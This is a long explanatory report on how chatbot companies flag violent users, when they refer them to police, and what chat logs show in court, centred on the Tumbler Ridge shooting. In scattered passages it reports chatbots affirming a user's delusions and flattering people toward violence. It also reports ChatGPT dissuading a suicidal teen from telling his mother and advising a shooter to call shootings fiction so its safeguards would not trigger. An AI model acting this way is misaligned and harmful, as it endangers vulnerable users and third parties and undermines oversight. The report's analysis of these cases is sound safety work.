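People who post about their chatbots differ from those who don't, and the choice of forum can make users look devoted or desperate. Varadarajan and colleagues could check part of this because they had built their survey from Reddit posts. They filtered 3.3 million posts down to 2,008 and used 230 of those to draw up a list of themes. In the survey, a common reason for using chatbots was thinking a problem too minor for professional help, which was missing from the list. People who think that are presumably also less likely to post about the problem in a mental health forum. Researchers can use posts to find questions to ask, but to answer them they need a sample that doesn't depend on who chose to post.

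What people write is also an uncertain sign of how they feel. The programs in the Replika study were trained to recognize the language of forums rather than diagnoses, and Yuan and colleagues warn that they may misread groups whose language was rare in the training data. Sehgal and colleagues found that even private chats barely distinguished people with more depressive symptoms from others. In public, people also write for an audience. A friendly forum may make it easier to admit to loneliness, so more posts about loneliness could mean that someone has found support. How much people post can also change, but the direction can depend on the method. By one of the Replika study's calculations, Replika users posted 18 percent more than users in the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude forums, and by the other they posted less.

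None of the people who wrote these posts agreed to take part in research. Asking thousands of pseudonymous users for permission would be difficult, and those who agreed might differ from the rest. But someone describing suicidal thoughts to strangers in the same position may not expect to appear in a paper. Quotations carry the greatest risk because anyone can search for a distinctive phrase, find the account and read the person's other posts. Varadarajan and colleagues kept no usernames or links and reworded every example. Zhu and colleagues say they summarized posts instead of quoting them, but their paper prints many phrases in quotation marks, including some about breakdowns and relapses.

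Other researchers can't check whether the rewording is fair, because neither team shares the original posts. This is a minor problem for findings about thousands of people, where the numbers matter more than any example. It is more serious for studies that rest on a close reading of a few posts, but researchers could ask those few writers for permission to quote them.

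## What chatbot companies can detect and when they call the police

Anyone who sees an alarming post on a public forum can report it, but usually only the company that runs a chatbot can see an alarming conversation with it, so the company has to decide whether to tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to call the police about a user in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She killed eight people in February 2026.

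### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for extensive conversations describing gun violence scenarios. Mother Jones reports that employees debated whether to notify the police and that the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI's threshold for a referral (a company's own decision to report a user to the police) was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI said it had not identified credible or imminent planning, according to 1News (2026), but it banned the account.

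On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, shot and killed two members of her family at home. She also killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and then herself. About 25 other people were hurt, according to police figures in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later. The company discovered only after the attack that she had a second ChatGPT account. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, writes that she kept using ChatGPT through various accounts after the ban. In April, Mother Jones reported that it was still unclear what she had used the second account for and why OpenAI had missed it.

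*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* reports that Canadian ministers met OpenAI executives in late February and called the meeting "disappointing". Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, then wrote to the government that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible and would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered it today. OpenAI gave this assurance knowing how the case had ended, which makes it less informative. It would be more useful if the company had said how many other accounts with similar conversations it would now refer, since nearly all of those users will never attack anyone.

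The killings came more than seven months after the flag, so the attack probably wasn't imminent in the ordinary sense in June 2025. OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly, and the problem may have been the rule itself. The policy it published in April 2026 still uses the word "imminent". If Van Rootselaar's first account would now qualify, the company must be interpreting that word much more loosely.

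British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco on September 21, 2026. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. The province bases this allegation on what whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI says that staff considered a referral and concluded that the conversations did not warrant one, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

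The province is asking for damages and for a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its costs include mental health care and a new school to replace the one being demolished. Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI has refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province therefore appears to be suing over conversations it hasn't read. A victim of the shooting has sued OpenAI separately.

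After the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, Canadian authorities promised to make technology companies report threats. In September, Sharma was still describing an "urgent need for strong national safeguards", as Omid (2026) reports in *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*.

### What a call might have changed

The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026). This is possible but far from certain, because the police already knew Van Rootselaar. Officers had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. Police once took guns from the home and later returned them, though authorities say she used other guns in the attack. She had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalization,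 and had engaged heavily with violent and extremist content online.

OpenAI knew only what she had typed, but a referral would have let the police consider it alongside what they knew about the fire and the guns. That is a better argument for calling than the content of the chats alone, although the officer who received the report might have only added it to the file.

Little is known about whether ChatGPT influenced her, so for now the case is much better evidence of what a company can notice than of what a chatbot can cause. The province alleges that she used ChatGPT to plan the attack, but nobody has published the June 2025 chats. Violent scenarios could be rehearsal, fantasy or fiction.

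### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems scan users' content and behavior using classifiers, reasoning language models, blocklists, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files.

Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. After a ban, OpenAI tries to close the user's other accounts and block new ones, and the user can appeal. Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, assessing the risk with structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioral experts on difficult cases. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI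 notifies the police.

Under the looser criteria, a user doesn't have to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. This makes sense, because few people planning one would tell a chatbot all three. But those details help distinguish a plan from a fantasy, so reviewers need other evidence when they are missing. OpenAI hasn't explained what that evidence is.

Human review is also slower than a conversation. According to an analysis by the television station WCTV, cited by Mother Jones, the suspect in the Florida State shooting got his last answer from ChatGPT less than three minutes before the first victim was shot. No reviewer could have read the exchange, investigated it and reached the police in that time. Only an automatic refusal could have made a difference, but a hunter might also have asked his last question, a practical one about a firearm. When a Mother Jones reporter asked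 ChatGPT a different practical question about a gun, without giving a purpose, it gave detailed tips, and it did so again when the reporter added a remark that might have raised suspicion.

OpenAI announced stricter rules on October 30, 2026, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). If someone's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that could be misused. It will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. OpenAI also plans to apply the stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations when someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information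 For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

When a company ends a conversation or closes an account, the chatbot stops answering, but the company also sees less of what the user does next. A threat assessor (a specialist who judges whether someone is moving toward violence) told Mother Jones that people often get around a ban and keep going. A source in Canadian law enforcement suspected that OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar to limit its own risk, leaving her free to use another chatbot.

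Some conversations get little or no scrutiny. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through business accounts, under terms that mostly keep OpenAI from seeing their chats. The company reserves the right to monitor these chats for safety, but an AI industry source told Mother Jones that they are often "a total blind spot". Another threat assessor described half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of them about possible workplace violence. Investigators found the chats only because they were already looking into those people for other reasons.

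### Warning signs spread over several chats

Suppose a user named Dana writes on Monday that her former manager deserves to suffer. On Friday she opens a new chat and asks how to find someone's home address. Read alone, Friday's question could come from a person sending wedding invitations.

OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" in May 2026 to deal with this problem. A specially trained model writes a short factual note about a worrying conversation, and ChatGPT can use the note in later ones. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. If ChatGPT had a note about Monday's conversation, it might ask Dana why she wants the address or decline to help her find it.

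In OpenAI's tests on risks that emerge across several conversations, the rate of safe replies rose by 52 percent for harm to others and 39 percent for suicide and self-harm. Within single long conversations, where other training was also involved, it rose by 16 percent for harm to others and 50 percent for suicide and self-harm. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

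OpenAI also rated the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes. If a note about a novelist's draft left out that the violence was fictional, the novelist could get guarded answers in later chats without knowing why. That is tolerable as long as the notes only influence ChatGPT's replies, which is how OpenAI describes their use. Reviewers deciding on referrals could also find such notes useful, but then a mistake might lead police to go to someone's home.

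### Parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI has treated suicidal users differently from threatening ones. In an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, it said it was sending conversations about harming others to a small review team, but was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Under the April 2026 policy, OpenAI likewise reserves police referrals for harm to others. For users at risk of suicide, ChatGPT suggests crisis lines, professionals and people they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help.

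OpenAI can also alert people other than the police. Since the fall of 2025, parents have been able to link their account to their teenager's. They can't read the conversations, but if the system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may send the parents the information they need to keep the teenager safe. In April, it announced a trusted contact feature that lets an adult choose someone for OpenAI to notify when the adult may need support.

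An alert like this might have helped Adam Raine, since ChatGPT allegedly talked him out of telling his mother how he felt. But he died months before OpenAI introduced the alerts, and they would have worked only if his parents had linked their account to his. People who hide suicidal thoughts, as Sophie Rottenberg did from her therapist, might not name a contact, although they could name one while they are well and leave the setting on. An alert can also cause harm if a parent is the cause of the distress.

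### Why most alarms would be false

Very few people who write about violence are planning it. As the earlier estimates of suicidal and psychotic users showed, small errors matter when a condition is rare, and planned attacks are far rarer than either condition.

Suppose 90 of a chatbot's 900 million weekly users are planning an attack, and a detector correctly flags 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 81 people who are planning an attack and about 900,000 who are not.

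Before a flag, the odds that a user is planning an attack are 1 to 10 million. The detector is 900 times as likely to flag a user who is planning an attack as one who isn't (0.9/0.001), so by Bayes' rule a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 11,000. The detector is very good by ordinary standards, but its flag is nowhere near enough to justify calling the police.

Human review helps a lot if the reviewers are accurate. Suppose they keep 90 percent of the real cases and dismiss 99 percent of the false ones, and investigators with additional evidence then do equally well:

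| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share planning an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weekly users | 90 | 899,999,910 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the detector | 81 | 900,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Kept by human reviewers | 73 | 9,000 | 1 in 124 |
| Kept after further investigation | 66 | 90 | 42% |

At the end, 156 people remain, and 42 percent of them are planning an attack. The process has missed 24 other planners. If there were only nine planners at the start, about seven percent of the final group would be planning an attack.

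Looser criteria would catch more planners but also refer more innocent people. If investigators kept 95 percent of the real cases but dismissed only 95 percent of the false ones, they would catch 69 planners instead of 66 and refer 450 innocent people instead of 90.

Reviewing 900,000 flags a week at five minutes each would take 75,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 1,900 people. OpenAI seems to have far fewer reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. A company with few reviewers would have to raise the detector's threshold and miss more planners, or have another program do the first round of review.

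The table also assumes that each stage makes its mistakes independently, which is unrealistic if every stage reads the same chat. If the detector mistakes a thriller writer's first-person draft for a real threat, the reviewer may well do the same, and a third reader would add little. Evidence from outside the chat is much more useful, such as whether the person has threatened someone directly or recently bought a gun. The police often have this information, but the company rarely does. To judge a user reasonably accurately, the company may therefore have to tell the police while the chance that the user is dangerous is still low.

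The lowest acceptable chance that a reported user is a planner depends on what the police do with the report. At 1 in 124, it may be reasonable for an officer to check whether the police already have a file on the person. Sending armed officers to each person reported would frighten 123 innocent people for every planner they reached, and some of those innocent people would be in a crisis of their own.

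### What is known about the referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That averages about 15 a week, a tenth of the number at the end of the example. The difference could mean that OpenAI has strict criteria for referrals, that it misses many people planning harm, or that there are fewer of them. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without those outcomes, outsiders can't calculate how often OpenAI was right.

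OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It hasn't committed to including the number of referrals by country or the number of accounts it banned. The most useful figures would be how many referred users the police considered dangerous after investigating, and how many attackers had accounts that OpenAI had flagged but not referred.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to news reports on two cases. In one, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil allegedly told ChatGPT over two months that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral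 may have saved the child's life, or it may have led to a man being detained for messages about a plan that wasn't real.

The other link is to a report on a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article based on a USA Today report, gives more detail about a case from the same county, which may be the same one. A 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst began by telling ChatGPT about a breakup. His messages turned into threats to rape and murder his former girlfriend, and he later threatened her family in them too. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May 2026 federal agents gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff's office. An officer who read them saw repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

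The police then visited the woman, who had saved many harassing and threatening messages that he had sent her directly. By asking the person at risk, the police got the kind of outside evidence that an alarming chat needs. He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, and received eight years' probation with no prison time. He must wear an ankle monitor for the first two years, and he may not own guns or contact her, according to APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026).

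The plea confirms that he had threatened her, but not that he would have carried out the threats. In this case and the Brazilian one, investigators reportedly received only the user's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Those messages may be enough to judge a threat, but they don't show whether the chatbot discouraged or encouraged the user.

OpenAI reports far more users for child exploitation than for violence. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, it sent 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, and hash matching recognizes copies of known images with few errors. Companies have no such legal duty to report violent plans, and hash matching can't detect them because there are no known copies to compare them with.

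Anthropic, Google and Character.AI don't appear to have published comparably detailed rules on when they report violent users. Police records show that Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its own staff and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Users made five of the threats in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave the police identifying information about those users even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. These reports don't show what the company does when the possible victim is someone outside it.

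### The dispute over a duty to report

Canadian officials and some threat assessors most want companies to report more. Threat assessors have long dealt with attackers who reveal their intentions to others beforehand, which they call leakage. In many earlier shootings, a relative, teacher or colleague had noticed something, but nobody combined the information. Chatbot conversations may contain more leakage than social media ever did, and the public can't see it. A threat assessment leader in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that organizations often document a concern, then worry about wrongly reporting someone and persuade themselves not to. As far as outsiders know, that describes OpenAI's June 2025 decision fairly well.

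Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, objects that "this kind of monitoring produces lots of false alarms" and that the police don't always respond appropriately to reports. The base-rate example supports his first point, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting partly illustrates the second, because the police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar. After the shooting, OpenAI gave similar reasons for its caution, citing users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family.

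Wider reporting may also lead people to stop confiding in chatbots. APPSO raises the concern that users who fear surveillance will censor themselves, including some who need help. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues provides indirect evidence for this among people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems. Twenty-one percent of participants had turned to a chatbot partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. If they came to fear the same consequences from telling a chatbot, some would tell nobody.

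If people who are planning violence avoid discussing it with a chatbot, the company gets no warning, but those people also lose a source of information and agreement. A careful planner can evade monitoring by hiding the purpose of each question, so the people referred to police will mostly be impulsive or unguarded. Some of them are dangerous, as the Florida threats suggest, and others are only venting.

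APPSO compares the dilemma to the Tarasoff case, in which California's highest court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. The therapist in that case had alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go, and he later killed the woman he had threatened. A therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while a chatbot company works from transcripts and has hundreds of millions of users.

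American companies have no comparable duty so far. The Stored Communications Act allows them to disclose a user's messages in an emergency but doesn't require it. OpenAI has argued in one of the Florida State suits that it had no duty to warn. German distrusts police referrals but thinks companies should be liable when their products encourage people to do harm. These positions are compatible because a company can make its chatbot less likely to encourage harm without reporting anyone.

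If courts held companies liable for each attack they failed to report but not for false alarms, the safest policy for a company would be to report almost everything, since most of the harm from false alarms would fall on the people the police visit. A reporting law could reduce this problem by requiring referrals to go first to threat assessment teams, in which mental health specialists work with the police and can gather more facts before deciding whether anyone should visit the person. Those teams would need enough staff, though. Even with the very accurate reviewers in the example, the teams would receive about 9,000 cases a week if the company referred everyone its reviewers had not cleared.

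## What investigators can learn from chat records

OpenAI's referrals lead the police from a chat to a person, but other investigations start with a person who has died or made a threat. The police, or lawyers in a later lawsuit, want to know what that person told a chatbot. They may find the messages on a phone or computer, get them from relatives who can open the account, or ask the company for them. The company usually requires a legal order but can make an exception in an emergency.

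### On the phone or computer

Relatives and friends can read chats without a court order if they can unlock the device, which is how Sophie Rottenberg's conversations were found. Anyone logged in to a ChatGPT account can also export its history. But a relative who types a question into the app adds to the record. To avoid changing the original, forensic examiners copy the drive and work on the copy.

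In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) removed the program from a computer and looked for what remained. The computer's working memory, which is cleared when the machine restarts, still contained text that ChatGPT had written. Traces in the Windows settings survived a shutdown, but they mostly show that the program had been on the computer.

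Companion apps can leave much more data behind. In *Ex Machina*, Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026) installed six companion apps on a simulated Android phone, chatted with them and then deleted what they could.

| App | Where it keeps chats | What remained after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replika | On the phone | Full conversations in crash-report files |
| Linky.AI | On the phone | The original chat, untouched |
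| Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI | On the phone | Deleted chats in a database log file |
| Character.AI | On the company's servers | Nothing the team could reach |
| Kindroid | Mostly on servers | Nothing the team could reach |

For the last two apps, the phone held login credentials that let the team download undeleted chats from the servers. Character.AI's data also included the user's city, postal code and coordinates, which could help show where a phone was. Replika kept a list of facts it had inferred about the user, so an investigator shouldn't treat them as the user's own statements.

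Some people run a language model on their own computer, so no company can flag their chats or hand them over under a warrant. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested three programs used for this and recovered users' messages as readable text. Jeong, Lee and Park (2025) had already examined the traces that such programs leave in *LangurTrace*, although Murtuza calls his study the first of its kind. Neither Murtuza nor Kankanamge and colleagues tested computers with encrypted drives, and encryption could prevent these methods from working.

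Examiners calculate a file's hash, or digital fingerprint, when they collect the file and again before they present it in court. If the hashes match, the file hasn't changed since collection, but it may have been incomplete or fake to begin with. Investigators can't check a log by asking the chatbot the same questions again, because its answers may differ. Comparing the copy on the device with the company's copy is a better test, since a forger would have to change both.

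American federal courts also apply the Daubert standard, under which judges consider, among other things, whether experts have tested a method and know its error rate. Comeaux and colleagues' tool recovered chats from all six apps, but they tested it on a small set of messages they had written themselves. Its error rate is therefore uncertain, because nobody knows how many messages it would miss on a phone that someone had used for a year.

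### From the company

OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) treats account information differently from conversations. Investigators can use a non-content request, such as a subpoena, to obtain a user's name, email address and payment details. They can use a content request, usually a search warrant, to obtain what the user typed or uploaded and what ChatGPT answered. In an emergency request, the police ask for data without a legal order and explain why they have no time to get one. OpenAI may then disclose the data if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. Anthropic uses nearly the same three categories.

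| Requests OpenAI received | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to about two thirds of the non-content requests and 62 of the 75 content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. Its report doesn't explain why it disclosed no data for the other nine. They may not have been real emergencies, or OpenAI may have found no matching account.

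OpenAI received 146 content requests in the first half of 2026, about eleven times the 13 it received in the second half of 2024. It made more referrals than that on its own initiative in the following three months. Content requests have grown because more people use ChatGPT now, and probably also because more detectives think to ask about it. The counts cover every kind of crime and don't separate out requests about violence. The table omits national security requests, because American law lets companies publish only a range for them, which was 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025.

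Police can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they obtain a warrant, and can extend this once by another 90 days. Without such a request, the data may be deleted. They also have to identify the account, so a warrant for one account would not cover a second one they don't know about, like the one OpenAI discovered after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Police outside the United States often have to go through a treaty process. In a case like the Pirkkala stabbing, Finnish police would normally need help from the Irish authorities, because an Irish company provides ChatGPT to most of Europe.

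Civil litigants face more obstacles. OpenAI accepts civil subpoenas only through California courts, warns that a name or phone number may not be enough to find an account, and may object if the requester hasn't first tried to get the chats from the other party (OpenAI, 2026). It generally notifies users before disclosing their data to police or litigants, unless the law forbids it or notice would be dangerous.

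If OpenAI is the defendant, the court can order it to produce the logs and can also decide whether the public may read them. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's logs be released on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The plaintiffs had evidently seen the logs by then, since they had asked for some redactions. OpenAI had wanted to keep all the logs secret, citing the police investigation and Canadian privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy.

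Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. That finding is limited to what OpenAI showed in one dispute over secrecy. If other courts went further and held that the law doesn't cover chatbots, companies could no longer cite it to withhold chats from litigants.

### What a log establishes

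Suppose the police obtain the chats of Dana, the invented user who attacked her former manager. The timestamps show whether she asked how to find a home address before or after she wrote that he deserved to suffer. The messages show what she said she intended, what she had learned and how the chatbot answered. They don't show what the company knew, because any flags and staff discussions are in separate records. For example, the Tumbler Ridge chat logs can't show whether OpenAI's staff recommended calling the police.

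A log also shows which account was used, but not who was typing. If Dana's brother could have used her laptop, the police would need other evidence of who wrote the messages, such as where each of them was at the time.

Even when investigators know who wrote a message, the writer may not have meant it. To test their tool, Comeaux and colleagues told all six companion apps that they had robbed a convenience store, so the logs contain a confession to a crime that never happened. Investigators could also mistake a sincere message for fiction. According to CP24, Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to describe mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical to get around its safeguards. If so, the label "fiction" in a log is weak evidence that the user was only writing a story.

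Logs can also have gaps. In one suit against OpenAI, the court excluded temporary and deleted chats from a sample of logs that the company had to hand over, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Courts can also make companies keep records they would otherwise delete. One order required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output for more than 400 million users, according to the Los Angeles Daily Journal, so a chat that has vanished from a user's screen may still exist on the company's servers. If Dana's log is blank for a week, she may have felt better, deleted her chats or switched to another chatbot, and her sister might know which.

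### The missing chats in the Greenwich case

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had posted hours of videos of himself scrolling through his conversations with ChatGPT. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, report that the chatbot told him he was not mentally ill and affirmed his belief that his mother was monitoring him. The public chats contain no discussion of killing his mother or himself.

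Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that OpenAI had declined to provide the full chat history. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but did not address the allegations.

The missing messages could help either side. If Soelberg wrote that he wanted to kill his mother, OpenAI had a warning on its servers, and the estate's case is much stronger. If ChatGPT urged him to see a doctor, the estate is wrong to claim that the chatbot never suggested a mental health professional. Nobody can prove that claim from the videos, because Soelberg chose what to show in them. In the Raine case, OpenAI searched the boy's history and counted more than 100 suggestions to seek help. If only the company has the full record, it can publish such counts only when they help its defense.

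However, declining to share a log before a lawsuit differs from hiding it from a court. OpenAI may also have had privacy reasons, since the account belonged to the killer. Adams, whose estate wanted the chats, never used ChatGPT.

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, has sued OpenAI over the deaths in state court, and Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate, has sued in federal court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The first suit centers on the killing and the second on the suicide. OpenAI asked the federal judge in March 2026 to dismiss the second suit as a duplicate, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. The judge let it continue on April 13 because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue, the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal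 wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. Neither court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

### Warnings that no acquaintance hears

Leakage, an attacker's hints to others beforehand, can help prevent an attack only if somebody hears it. A student whose friend tells him to stay home on Friday can ask why or tell a teacher. If the friend hints at his plans only to a chatbot, no classmate hears it, and the company that runs the chatbot may not notice either.

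Chatbots can make an attack harder to foresee if the attacker confides in one instead of a friend, because the friend then gets no warning. But if the attacker would otherwise have told nobody, the chat log contains a warning that would not have existed. Researchers could compare how often attackers who used chatbots and attackers who didn't confided in other people, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

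Threat assessors told Mother Jones that someone with violent thoughts can get much closer to acting on them with a chatbot's help than by searching the web. They said that in some of their most serious cases, a chatbot's advice and flattery had fueled delusions and sped up plans for violence. Someone intervened in each case before any violence occurred. The assessors have not published the cases, so outsiders can't check what the chatbots wrote or whether the people would have attacked. Assessors also meet only people who have already alarmed someone, but they can interview those people and their families, so they may understand a case better than someone who has only the chat log.

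One assessor with decades of experience said that young mass shooters are often highly ambivalent about killing others and themselves. He recommends asking them what is wrong and encouraging them to tell an adult. So investigators should look for doubts in a log as well as threats. If a user wrote that he didn't really want to go through with it, the next reply may be the best evidence of whether the chatbot made things better or worse.

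A Texas teenager's conversations show how hard it is to predict an attack from a chat log. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Mother Jones, he spent hours having ChatGPT write scenarios of a shooting at his school. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and they had made the same decision about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but the company knows of no violence by the teenager since.

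### Does counterterrorism monitoring miss these conversations?

Counterterrorism officers intercept communications, watch social media and rely on informants and worried relatives. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, argues that none of these methods detects a private conversation with a chatbot. He cites five cases from 2025 and 2026: attacks in Pirkkala and Tumbler Ridge, bombings in Las Vegas and Palm Springs, and an attempted knife attack in Israel. In nearly all of them, he writes, existing monitoring could not detect the use of AI.

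Varga also argues that a chatbot can radicalize someone even if no extremist is directing it. He says that users experience the resulting beliefs as their own because the chatbot reflects their reasoning back to them. Programs that try to discredit a recruiter then have nobody to discredit. He wants companies to watch how conversations develop over weeks, and threat assessors to ask people routinely about their chatbot use. Varga developed a product that monitors conversations with AI for signs of radicalization, so he has an interest in the first recommendation.

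Varga is right that ordinary monitoring can't detect these chats, but an attacker can still come to notice in other ways. In Tumbler Ridge, the police already knew the shooter, and OpenAI had flagged her account. Varga writes that no mechanism existed to pass that flag to the authorities, but OpenAI could have called the police and chose not to. The Pirkkala case supports his argument better, because the boy's hundreds of searches would have alarmed anyone who saw them, and his manifesto reached a newspaper only just before the attack. In the Florida State case, the published excerpts contain no stated plan, so even someone reading the chats as they happened would have had to infer one.

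The evidence that chatbots radicalized these attackers is weaker. Varga concedes that several of them used chatbots mainly as a source of information. His clearest example of a deeper influence, Tumbler Ridge, relies on allegations in lawsuits. Others should be able to check some of those allegations against the logs that Corley ordered released.

Allen (2025), in *You Talkin’ to Me?*, considers radicalization by chatbot real but exceedingly rare. Writing before Tumbler Ridge, he found only two possible political cases, the Windsor Castle intruder and a 17-year-old in France accused of preparing a jihadist attack. The teenager said ChatGPT had partly radicalized him, but a defendant has an obvious reason to blame a chatbot. The Pirkkala attacker wanted to become famous, and the Greenwich killing grew out of delusions about a relative. Better counterterrorism monitoring might not have covered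 either case, but a school, a doctor or a local threat assessment team might have had a chance to notice.

Asking about chatbots is the easier of Varga's two main recommendations to support. It takes little effort, requires no new surveillance, and applies to people who have already given someone reason to worry. Watching everyone's conversations for weeks would have the same problem as OpenAI's detectors, because far more people hold a grievance for a month than ever attack anyone.
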